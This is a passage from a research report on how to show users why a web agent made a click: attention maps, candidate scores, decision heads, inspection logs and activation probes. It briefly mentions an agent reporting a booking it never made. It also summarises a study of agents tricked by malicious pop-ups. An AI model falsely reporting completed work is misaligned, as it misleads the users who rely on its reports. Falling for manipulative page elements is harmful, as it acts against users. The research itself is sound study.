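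Fok and Weld's theory allows for this case. They imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. They predict that drawing only the route to its chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two routes, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it suggests that a list of the flights the agent compared, with prices, would be worth showing because it makes the answer easier to check. Highlights without prices would not do this. Even the list would omit flights that the agent never loaded, so the user would also need to know that it had not clicked the button to load them.

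Automatic checks can also miss faulty reasoning behind a correct result. Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight language models to look for errors in 237 worked solutions to physics questions. Giving the models the correct final answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but did not raise it when the solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A web agent can likewise reach the right page by a route that will fail next time, and the page will still pass a check.

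A user who wants to repair a workflow also needs more than a report that the result is wrong. From "The number of adults is wrong", the user can't tell whether the agent never received the right button or misclicked. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging. Still, repair does not always require a diagnosis. ReUseIt's fallback actions raised the success rate even though no one had established what went wrong inside the agent. Knowing the cause matters most when no attempt has succeeded, or when a website changes and the old fix stops working.

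The two approaches therefore suit different failures.

| Failure | Visible in the result? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of passengers | Yes, in a booking summary | The cause, if the user will reuse the workflow |
| Agent reports a booking it never made | Yes, if the user looks for a confirmation | The step where the run stopped |
| Cheaper flight overlooked | No | The alternatives with their prices, and any unopened options |
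| Right flight reached by an unreliable route | No | The cause, if the user will reuse the workflow |
| Wrong files deleted | Yes, but too late | A list of files before the agent deletes them |

Someone making a single booking mostly faces the first two, and a clear summary and confirmation would help them more than highlighted elements. The case for showing what the agent considered is strongest when the agent may have overlooked an option or when the workflow will run again.

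## Whether attention maps show what decided a click

Such a display needs software that can identify which elements the agent considered. Liu and colleagues suggest using the model's attention, the weights that control how much information the model takes from each part of its input. These weights are easy to turn into a heat map because the model already computes them and each weight for the screenshot belongs to a particular spot. It is much less clear whether a "+" that appears bright on the map influenced the click.

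### How attention works

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, cuts a screenshot into a grid of small squares called patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and puts these lists in a sequence with the text tokens. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from the tokens before it, and attention sets how much it takes from each.

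The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the others, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it adds. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, stops long keys from producing extreme scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

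An attention map shows these weights but not V. A patch with a weight of 0.67 would therefore be the brightest spot on the map even if its value were close to zero and it contributed almost nothing. The weights must also add up to 1, so some patches receive weight even when nothing on the page is relevant.

Each layer also runs many copies of this calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, that has 1,024 heads. This version produces 1,024 maps for each token it writes, so anyone who wants a single picture has to choose among them or combine them.

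### From weights to a heat map

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) maps attention in models that answer questions about images. For each image patch, the researchers took the attention weights from the position where the answer begins, averaged them over the heads in each layer, and laid the results over the image. Some of the models first compress the patches into fewer tokens, so for those the researchers also traced the weights back through the compression. Finally, they had to choose whether to use one layer or the average of all layers.

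Some patches are bright on such a map whatever the question. To remove them, Zhang and Khayatkhoei's team ran the model a second time with a neutral prompt and divided one map by the other, patch by patch:

relative attention = attention with the real question / attention with "Write a general description of the image."

A patch with a weight of 0.04 both times scores 1, while a patch that rises from 0.002 to 0.006 scores 3. The division can also magnify noise, since a patch that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 scores 3 too.

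The researchers tested this on questions about text in photographs. In all four models, the box that held the answer got more relative attention in most layers than the average box of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Giving LLaVA-1.5 a close-up of the region with the most relative attention also raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2%. Relative attention therefore tends to be high on the part of an image that a question is about. However, the box with the answer got about as much relative attention when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so high attention on a button would not show that the model had read it correctly.

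Gradient methods start from the output instead. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which An and Joe used on photographs, takes the gradient of a label's score with respect to signals inside the network and highlights the regions whose signals raise the score. The map is specific to one output, such as "bull mastiff", whereas attention weights have no direct link to the final score.

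Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), who studied agents and pop-ups in *LaSM*, consider Grad-CAM mainly suited to classifiers, which give one score per label, while an agent writes a series of tokens. One adaptation, by Zhang and Khayatkhoei's team, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the first token of the answer and discards negative values. Close-ups chosen this way brought LLaVA-1.5 to 56.1%, slightly above its score with relative attention. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may be quite different from the effect of removing a whole button.

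### What maps of agents show

Researchers have made attention maps for agents too, mostly to improve the agents rather than to inform users. In *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained SE-GUI, a model that turns an instruction into a position on the screen. To make a map, they took the attention weights from the tokens the model writes to the image, averaged them over all layers and resized the result to match the screenshot.

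When a model missed its target, the map was either bright in roughly the right region but not precisely on the target, or dark in the relevant region. On Booking.com, the first pattern would fit a misplaced click and the second would fit an overlooked button. Liu and colleagues want users to see this distinction.

Yuan and colleagues used the maps to filter their training examples. They kept an example only if at least one point inside the target's box was brighter than a set threshold and the box was brighter on average than the whole screenshot. Over three rounds of training, accuracy on a hard test with professional software rose from 40.0% to 46.6%. This suggests the maps carry some information about whether the model had found the target, although part of the gain may come from the extra training.

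Yan and colleagues studied agents facing malicious pop-ups, which an agent should close by clicking a cross rather than pressing "confirm". They made relative attention maps for Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. In the examples they show, the deeper layers attend more to both the cross and the confirm button. If only those two buttons were bright on the maps, a user might reasonably conclude that the agent had narrowed its options to them.

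The researchers then compared small blocks of patches around each button across pairs of runs. Up to about layer 21, the blocks looked almost the same whether both runs were correct or one was wrong. They began to differ between layers 21 and 26, which suggested that the agent decided in these layers. To test this, Yan and colleagues strengthened the layers by multiplying their internal weights by 1.1, and the agent became worse at closing pop-ups. The agent improved when they strengthened layers 7 to 18 instead, closing up to 84.8% of pop-ups.

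So the change worked in layers where right and wrong runs had looked nearly identical. One explanation is that the choice is mostly made in the middle layers and the later layers mainly reflect it. If so, a map of the late layers would show the choice but not what led to it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers strengthened the other main component of each layer along with attention, and strengthening either one alone made the agent less robust.

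### Complications on a web page

A web agent writes a rationale and then a command, whereas a model that answers a question about a photograph may write one word. Each of the agent's tokens has its own attention maps, so it isn't obvious which token to use. Wahba and colleagues found that when a model describes a picture, the map for "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse. Similarly, an agent may settle on a button while writing its rationale, well before it writes any coordinates. The map for the coordinates would then show where the agent aimed, while evidence of any comparison between buttons would be in earlier tokens.

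Many agents also receive the page as text. An agent that finds a button through its entry in the accessibility tree may hardly use the pixels, so the button could stay dark on the screenshot even though its text entry led to the click. SE-GUI's method would hide this reliance on text, because it discards attention to text and rescales the rest. Software could also highlight the text entries and link them to their elements on the page. This would give sharper outlines than patches do, but the highlights would be no easier to interpret.

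Attention maps can also fail to isolate small controls. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid. If a web page is 1,280 pixels wide, each patch covers about 53 pixels of that width, enough to hold a small "+" and some of what surrounds it. Newer models keep far more detail, but *LookWise* (2026), a paper on helping models examine small details, reports that the map often merges objects of the same kind into one region when they are close together. Two "+" buttons in the same passenger panel could be merged this way.

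Attention maps also contain patches that are bright for no useful reason, which researchers call attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that these patches draw attention because of their own internal properties, regardless of the text the model is processing. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found strong sinks in seven of ten models. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where the sinks were strongest, about four patches per image received 66% of the attention to the image, and none of them lay on the object in question.

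*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) tested four models on 1,800 questions and found that attention concentrates along the border of the image. Web pages tend to have menus, logos and cookie notices there. A user who saw the site menu highlighted on an attention map might think it had distracted the agent, even though the same area would have been highlighted for any task.

Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not release attention weights. The agent in the ReUseIt study ran on GPT-4o, so Liu and colleagues could not have built an attention display for it without OpenAI's help. The company that runs a model could compute the maps and show them to users, but outsiders could not check them.

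### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before vision-language models were common. Early studies of text models found attention heads with patterns people could interpret, such as one that linked a verb to its object, and many researchers took this as a sign that attention explained what the models did.

Jain and Wallace challenged the idea that attention explains a model's predictions in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They often found very different attention weights that led a trained text model to the same prediction. If a film review gets the same verdict whether the weight falls on "terrible" or on "the", then the weight on "terrible" does not explain the verdict. In the same year, Serrano and Smith tested the effect of removing words from the calculation. According to Kadem and Zheng, removing words with high attention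 often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes changed a great deal.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had worked out the alternative weights separately for each prediction, so a single trained model might not produce them all. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal weights to see whether the task needs attention at all. The second trains the same model several times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary between runs. The third gives the learned weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide, which should help it only if they contain real information about the words. The fourth trains a new model to make the same predictions with different attention weights.

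Their reply shows that the reliability of attention maps depends on the task and the model, and that a claim either way needs a test. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating faithful explanations from plausible ones, which only have to make sense to people. A heat map with a bright spot on the correct button is plausible, and people may trust it for that reason alone.

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether an attention map is faithful. Removing what a faithful map marks as important should change the output, and removing the rest should not. Kadem and Zheng point out that this test can mislead when two parts of a model do the same job, because removing either one has little effect and both look unimportant. Web pages raise the same problem because they repeat information. The number of adults may appear in both the passenger panel and the search bar, so hiding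 one may change nothing even if the agent used both.

### Tests on vision-language models

The sinks allow a modern version of Jain and Wallace's experiment. Zhang and Martin's team found that a sink's key points in almost the same direction as the key of a text token that also absorbs attention regardless of content. They adjusted only the sinks' keys to remove this pull on attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest patch went from never being on the object in question to being there 47% of the time, but the model gave the same answer in 99% of cases.

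Here the map changed greatly while the answers stayed the same, so most of the brightness in the original map had nothing to do with the answers. The corrected map looks better, but it still missed the object about half the time. The same correction hardly changed the map in the Gemma-4 models, where the bright patches carry information the model uses. A display would therefore have to handle attention maps differently for different models.

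*AnswerMap* (2026) tests attention maps in two other ways and compares them with its own kind of map. It makes this map by cutting an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, showing the model each strip on its own, and asking whether the object is there. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. In the first test, the model points to an object, and a good map should be bright at that point. The second test greys out the eighth of the image where the map is brightest. If the map is faithful, answers that were correct should change. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

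| Map | Brightness at the model's own point (0.5 is chance) | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% |
| Greying out one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.66 | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% |

Attention did worse than chance on the first test, which the paper attributes to attention sinks. On the second, the regions attention picked changed about twice as many answers as random regions did, but far fewer than those picked by the other methods. With a different set of questions, about objects and how they relate, attention did no better than random.

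The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is a little too strong. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.63 on the first test, above chance and ahead of the other existing methods. The comparison also used raw attention maps, without the neutral prompt or the removal of sinks, so the results are strong evidence against the simplest kind of attention map but weaker evidence against improved ones.

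AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the model's first word, so it also works with some closed models, and the researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol. However, it would be poorly suited to showing an agent's consideration set, because it shows where the model recognises something when asked directly, which may differ from what influenced a click. Someone also has to name the thing to look for. On a booking page, a narrow strip might also separate a "+" from the word "Adults" that gives it meaning.

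Other deletion tests give mixed results. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) hid the 30% of patches with the most attention in three families of small models. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, a modest drop for hiding almost a third of the picture. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), which trains a component to find the relevant regions, reports a much larger effect. Hiding the regions it attended to most cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention can therefore mark what a model needs when it is trained to do so. GUI-Actor, an agent that uses attention to choose where to click, is built on a similar idea.

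*AnswerMap* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the faithfulness of visual attention varies from one input to the next. Often, none of the regions that a model attended to was necessary by itself. This would help explain why the results disagree. It is also a problem for a display, because a user cannot tell whether the map they are looking at is faithful.

### Which heads to show

If only some heads matter, a display could leave out the rest. For each head, Wahba and colleagues' method estimates how much the model's score for a word would fall if that head could no longer attend to the image, then keeps the heads with the largest effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Across six models, blocking the heads it chose affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. The method comes closer to a faithful map than plain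 averaging does because it selects heads by their estimated effect. The tests used captions and photographs, and nobody has shown that the method works for an agent's clicks.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, found that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on a few attention heads. They asked eleven models to draw a box around an object described in words, a task similar to choosing where to click. Blocking 20 heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while blocking 20 random heads had little effect. A map that averages all the heads would nearly hide the ones that matter most.

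Which heads researchers find depends on how they look for them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, searched for the 100 most important heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in twelve ways. Two random halves of the same data gave lists with 96 to 99 heads in common. When they changed which tokens they read attention from, such as the words of the question or the words of the answer, typically only 49 of the 100 heads stayed on the list.

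Kadir and Sonntag then checked whether the model needed the heads on each list. After correcting for running many tests, they found that only two of the twelve lists were clearly more necessary than random heads from the same layers. Both lists came from reading the words of a request to find an object, whereas Park and colleagues got their best results from the words of the answer. Both studies may be right, because they used different tasks; Kadir and Sonntag's check was a multiple-choice question about a photograph. But a designer who wants to show the heads behind a click cannot simply take a list from either study.

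Kadir and Sonntag also tried to steer the model by forcing the heads on each list to attend to a chosen part of the image. No list moved the answers far in the intended direction, and two moved them the opposite way. None did reliably better than random heads from the same layers, and some random sets had a much stronger effect. So if someone forces attention onto the "+" beside Adults and the agent then clicks it, that does not show that the same heads caused the original click.

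### Brightness and mistakes

Attention maps give little support for warranted trust, because they mostly look the same whether the model is right or wrong. Mann and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention was in 3,090 cases and found almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was correct.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right place and still go wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test of models' written reasoning, describes cases in which the attention map highlights the right region but the written reasoning gets its details wrong. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the middle and late layers, objects a model has made up get as much visual attention as real ones. An agent that made up a "Confirm booking" button might therefore produce a bright spot on the map where no such button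 exists.

### What a bright or dark button tells the user

Suppose the map for the wrong click on Booking.com highlights the "+" beside Adults. The user would first need to know whether that spot is bright for every task, which the software could check with a neutral prompt. If the brightness depends on the task, the button was in the screenshot the model received, and the model probably connected that area with the request.

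The user still could not conclude that the agent had compared the two buttons and rejected the correct one. The map would look much the same if the agent had chosen the correct button but written the wrong coordinates, or if it had confused the two labels. The buttons are so close together that the brightness might even belong to the "+" beside Children.

A dark button on the map is even weaker evidence of what the agent considered. The model may have used the button's entry in the accessibility tree, or averaging may have hidden a few important attention heads. The agent may also have processed the button while writing its rationale, before generating the tokens that the map covers. Liu and colleagues hoped that highlighting would reveal when an agent had missed an important button, but an attention map cannot establish that. The saved input is better evidence of whether the button reached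 the model.

Attention maps are more useful to developers than to ordinary users, because developers can guess that a bright element influenced the click and test this by rerunning the step without it. If a product does show the maps to users, a label such as "areas with high attention" would be accurate, whereas "what the agent considered" would go beyond the evidence.

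## Reading candidate scores from inside the agent

An attention map can highlight a button that had no effect on the click. Some agents avoid this problem by scoring each option and using the scores to choose. Software can save the scores and show the user the options ranked by score. How much this ranking explains depends on which model produced the scores and whether those scores determined the action.

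### Ranking elements before the choice

*Mind2Web* (2023), the paper behind the dataset of the same name, presents MindAct, an agent that works in two stages. First, a small language model scores every element on the page for how well it fits the task and the actions so far. The score is based on the element's tag, text and main attributes, and on the text of its parent and child elements. A larger model then receives a shortened page containing only the top candidates and selects an element and an operation, such as a click.

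*Towards Sustainable Web Agents* (2025), which estimates how much energy web agents use, describes a typical set-up. As in SeeAct, the ranker keeps the 50 highest-scoring elements. Software then turns them into ten multiple-choice questions, each with five elements and the option "None". The larger model answers each question separately.

On Booking.com, MindAct's ranking could show whether the "+" beside Adults reached the larger model. If the button ranked 51st or lower, the larger model could not have chosen it. If it ranked third, the user would learn only that the larger model had the option, because the scores come from the ranker. The two "+" buttons might also have appeared in different questions, in which case the larger model did not compare them directly in that round. The larger model's answers to the questions, including each "None", record its choice better than the ranking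 does.

A ranker can also score a button badly because it lacks context. *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024) modifies MindAct by adding each candidate's neighbouring elements to the larger model's input text. This could help with a bare "+" whose label is a separate element beside it.

### Scores that select the click

*GUI-Actor* (2025) presents a model that scores patches of the screenshot instead of page elements. The model writes a special token that stands for the target, where other agents write coordinates. An added component compares this token with every image patch and converts the results into weights with a softmax, as in ordinary attention. The agent clicks where the weight is highest.

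The main objection to attention maps doesn't apply to these weights, because they directly determine the click. They also show alternatives. On one page, the instruction was "check shopping cart", and the highest weights fell on both the cart icon in the corner and a "shopping cart" link in the middle, either of which would have worked. When the researchers sampled three answers from agents that write coordinates, the points were almost identical, for example (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

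GUI-Actor can also use a second model to check up to 20 candidates, starting with the one with the highest weight. This model sees a red circle on the candidate and judges whether the spot fits the instruction. The agent takes the first candidate that passes a threshold. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional software, the check raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.2%. But the agent may no longer click the candidate with the highest weight, so a display would have to include the second model's judgments. The second model would not have judged any candidates ranked below the accepted one.

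GUI-Actor's weights show where an instruction might apply, but not which other instructions the agent could have followed. In one test, GPT-4o did the planning and GUI-Actor only found the targets. If the planner had written "add a passenger" on Booking.com, a map of the weights would show two bright "+" buttons, revealing that the instruction was ambiguous. If it had mistakenly written "add a child", the map would be bright beside Children, which would not reveal the error.

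The weights can also be misleading because all the patches compete for the same total. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, examined GUI-Actor's maps and found that irrelevant background often took weight from the target. For a small increase in a background patch's score, the effect on the target is approximately:

change in target's weight = −(target's weight × patch's weight × increase in patch's score)

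For example, if the target has a weight of 0.5 and a background patch has a weight of 0.2, raising the patch's score by 0.1 lowers the target's weight by about 0.01. Many patches with small weights can lower the target's weight as much as one patch with a large weight, since a thousand patches at 0.0004 each take up 0.4 of the total. A button can therefore have a low weight even when no other patch has a weight close to it.

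V2P changes the training to penalise weight outside the target and reward a peak at its centre. With the same training data, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 44.6% to 52.5%. Chen and colleagues examined 182 cases that V2P got right and GUI-Actor got wrong, and attributed 50.5% to background distraction and 35.7% to confusion between an element's centre and its edges.

V2P's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was still only 23.8% for elements smaller than about 28 by 28 pixels, up from 17.5%. It also sometimes fails when identical icons have different functions, as the two "+" buttons do. The training may make the map less useful for showing alternatives, because it lowers the weight of everything except the correct element, including plausible second choices.

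### A probability for every button

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, obtain a score for each element from an agent that normally writes its actions as text. The agent sees a screenshot with numbered boxes around the usable elements and writes a command such as "click(12)". Because it has to process the whole input before it writes anything, the researchers expected its activations to contain the choice by then. They added small networks called decision heads (unrelated to attention heads) to read the choice from the activations.

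One decision head chooses among eleven types of action, such as clicking or typing, and another chooses the box. The third chooses any text to enter from a list, or leaves the agent to write it. The additional training changes only the heads, not the underlying agent.

The head that chooses the box works in three steps. It averages the model's lists of numbers for all the 32-by-32-pixel patches that a box touches, which gives one list, v, for each box. It then compares v with u, a summary of the whole input that includes the task:

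score of box m = (W₁vₘ) · (W₂u) / √d

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers, and d is a fixed size, here 512. Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of box m = exp(score of box m) / sum of exp(score) over all boxes

The sum covers only boxes that allow the chosen type of action, so for typing it includes only text fields. The table below shows an example with three buttons and invented scores.

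| Button | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+" beside Children | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.53 |
| "+" beside Adults | 2.8 | 16.4 | 0.43 |
| "Done" | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.04 |

This list would show a user that the choice between the two "+" buttons was close. If the Adults button had scored −1 instead, its probability would have been about 0.02. The user could not tell from that low score whether the agent had overlooked the button or had considered and rejected it, since either could produce it. A button that the software had not put in a box would have no score.

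One score per element is also easier to show than a map of patches. Adding up the patch weights inside each box would favor larger boxes that enclose others. In 82% of the Mind2Web test steps, a larger candidate enclosed the correct box, so its total would have been at least as high. Gan and colleagues also tested a head that chose a patch first, in the style of GUI-Actor, but averaging over each box gave better results on four of five test sets.

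### What the confidence threshold does

Software multiplies the heads' probabilities for their chosen action type, box and text, leaving out any part the action doesn't need. If the product reaches a threshold, the agent performs the action the heads chose. Otherwise, it writes its own action as usual.

Suppose the heads give "click" a probability of 0.98 in the illustrative case. The confidence is then 0.98 × 0.53, or about 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would press the "+" beside Children. With a threshold of 0.9, it would ignore the heads and write its own command, which might name either button.

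Gan and colleagues tested the heads on two small open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of steps the larger model got right on four of the seven test sets.

| System | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | GUIAct, single-step | GUIAct, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50.4 | 44.5 | 84.4 | 58.8 |
| Heads alone | 41.7 | 41.2 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
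| Both, threshold 0.9 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 84.1 | 58.7 |
| Both, threshold 0.5 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 82.8 | 56.9 |

Across both models and all seven sets, accuracy with the strict threshold ranged from 0.3 points below the agent alone to 1.4 points above it, and the heads decided 12% to 64% of the steps. With the looser threshold, they decided 37% to 89%, which raised accuracy on new Mind2Web websites but lowered it by 1.0 to 1.9 points on GUIAct. The correct element was always among the boxes, so these tests do not cover buttons that the model is never shown.

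On WebArena, the looser threshold raised the success rate from 12.5% to 13.8% for the smaller model and from 13.6% to 14.6% for the larger one. It also cut the amount of generated text by more than half. The gain in success rate came entirely from tasks that followed the same template as a training task.

When the heads could not fall back on the agent, they scored 1.4 to 8.7 points below it. This is partly because the heads cannot write new text, but on Mind2Web clicks alone, the smaller model's heads were still about 5 points behind. The heads' ranking therefore does not always match the agent's. The two can disagree even when the heads are fairly confident. Of the steps that the smaller model's heads decided on new websites, the heads got 68.6% right and the agent would have got 60.3% right. The two must have produced different actions on at least 8.3% of those steps, although most of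 the net difference came from typing and menu choices.

A display would therefore need to show whether the heads or the agent made each choice. The ranked list shows the scores that selected the button when the heads decide, but when the agent takes over, it is only a separate prediction of what the agent might do. Unfortunately, the agent takes over on the uncertain steps, where a user is most likely to want an explanation.

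Low confidence is still a useful warning. On new websites, the agent was right on only 29.4% of the steps that the heads left to it. Such a warning supports warranted trust better than attention maps do. In one WebArena run, the heads' confidence was 0.49 and 0.34 on two clicks and at least 0.87 on two other steps. A user with limited time could check the two uncertain clicks first.

The threshold also matters for safety. In another run, the task was to delete all pending negative reviews in an online shop. The heads made all fourteen clicks themselves, with confidence between 0.66 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 would have passed some of those clicks to the agent, but the user would not have been asked to approve them.

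Training the heads and the agent together made the heads more accurate by 0.3 to 1.9 points but lowered the agent's accuracy by 0.5 to 4.9 points on the seven test sets. A company that wanted a more informative display might therefore end up with a worse agent. Adding heads to a fixed agent avoids this, but each model needs its own heads, and only someone with access to the model's activations can train them.

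### Inspecting candidates before acting

An agent can also leave a record by inspecting page elements through explicit commands. *Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent do this before it clicks or types. The paper calls these commands probes, but this report calls them "inspection calls" because "probe" is also the name of a type of classifier.

The agent has four such calls:

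- It can name an element from the DOM, and the software draws a box around it on the screenshot, with a close-up if needed.
- It can select a region of the screenshot and get a list of the DOM elements inside.
- It can mark a visible control that is missing from the DOM and give it a number for later use.
- It can attach a short note to an element, such as "price verified: $19.99".

None of these calls changes the page. The agent can make up to ten before each action. For the next few steps, software keeps details of the elements the agent inspected, acted on or wrote notes about. On Booking.com, the agent might inspect both "+" buttons before pressing one. The log would show both inspections, and the close-ups would show what the agent saw.

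Inspection also improved results on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks that require understanding images. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 54.1% to 61.2%, although it fell from 48.7% to 45.0% on the Reddit tasks. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 42.4% to 48.7% and took about 14% longer per task. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 24.6% to 18.0% when it only had instructions for using the calls, but reached 32.9% after training.

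This approach suits closed models because it needs no access to activations. One participant in the ReUseIt study asked to see what the agent had looked at, and this approach's log shows that more literally than a heat map would. However, Li and colleagues use the log as the agent's memory and did not study whether it helps people.

The log is an incomplete record of what the agent considered, because the agent can read and compare elements without inspecting them. Training can also change how much the log records. The small model made fewer inspection calls after its second round of training than after the first, even though it succeeded more often. The agent may therefore have overlooked an uninspected button, or recognised it without needing a closer look.

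An inspected element may also have had no effect on the action. Slight evidence suggests that inspected elements matter to later steps. The small model completed 32.6% of 305 tasks with a memory of what it had inspected, acted on or noted, and 31.0% with a memory of the elements it had acted on and their immediate neighbours, a difference of only about five tasks.

### Probes of tool-use decisions

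A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Several recent studies have used probes to predict, before an agent acts, whether it needs a tool such as a web search or a calculator.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on the steps of recorded agent runs. The probes predicted whether a step needed a tool with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-OSS missed about a third of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of those missed calls.

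*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports stronger results, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The signal was present even when a model failed to act on it.

Such probes could partly show what the ReUseIt participant wanted to see, an agent's "inactions". A display might report that the agent did not search even though its activations indicated a need to. However, each probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and "needs a tool" is much simpler than a ranking of all the buttons on a page.

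A readable signal may also play no part in the decision. Tatsat and Shater translated the activations into features that people can label, such as "numerical data", and removed the ten most important ones. This changed four of ten probe verdicts for GPT-OSS, but, as they acknowledge, the test does not show what controlled the model's own decision. On data like the training data, probes that used these easier-to-explain features were less accurate than probes that read the raw activations.

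*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) goes further by identifying a pattern in the activations that influences whether a model calls a tool. The pattern carries over between tools and subject areas. This evidence is causal, but it still concerns only a yes-or-no decision.

### When the agent invents a button

A ranked list of page elements cannot explain a click on something that isn't on the page. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied this error in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small text model, as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of available actions and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it produced, 32.6% were not on the list.

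In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the page, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Many of the invented elements had names that fit the agent's plan, such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore".

Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. In runs with invented actions, the most likely words in the later layers were ones such as "Search" and "Enter". The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one. This suggests that the model had selected a general type of action without connecting it to an element on the page.

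The researchers also trained probes to predict an invented action from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent had written any of its reasons or its command. The best probe had an AUC of 0.80, which means it would score a step that led to an invented action higher than one that led to a valid action about four times in five.

The researchers then used what a probe had learned to steer the agent, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. At the point where the agent begins to name its target, they pushed the activations towards the valid side of the direction that separated valid from invented actions. This fixed 85% of invented actions and broke 7% of valid ones. Doubling the strength of the push fixed none of the invented actions and broke 96.9% of the valid ones.

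The percentages appear to come from a test on only about 41 invented actions, so the 85% is uncertain. "Fixed" also means only that the new action was on the list, so steering could have replaced an invented search box with a real but useless link.

Aghzal and colleagues call their explanation partial because they could predict and change the error without finding out how the model produces it. They tried strengthening or weakening particular attention heads and feed-forward layers, the model's two main components. The best combination fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. These adjustments should have worked much better if only a few components caused the error, so the computation seems to be spread across many parts of the model.

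The agent also relied on different information at different steps. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same element name earlier in the run. When the researchers scrambled the list of actions, the agent could still recover the name from its history, so a display that always highlighted the current list as the source would have been wrong for some of those steps.

The steering direction also depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the same steering fixed 58% of invented actions, down from 85%. So the probe had learned something about the prompt's layout as well as about invented elements. Developers who relied on it in a product would need to retest it after every change to the prompt.

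A simpler safeguard against this error is for software to compare each command with the list of available actions and block any that do not match. This catches every invented element without reading the model's activations.

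## Testing influence by removing elements or steps

Most users and many researchers cannot see an agent's attention weights or candidate scores, but a removal test only requires running the agent again. The tester deletes or alters an element, such as the Adults row on Booking.com, and checks whether the agent still presses the "+" beside Children. Economists have worked out what this kind of test can prove about a shopper, and much of their reasoning applies to web agents.

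### What a changed choice reveals

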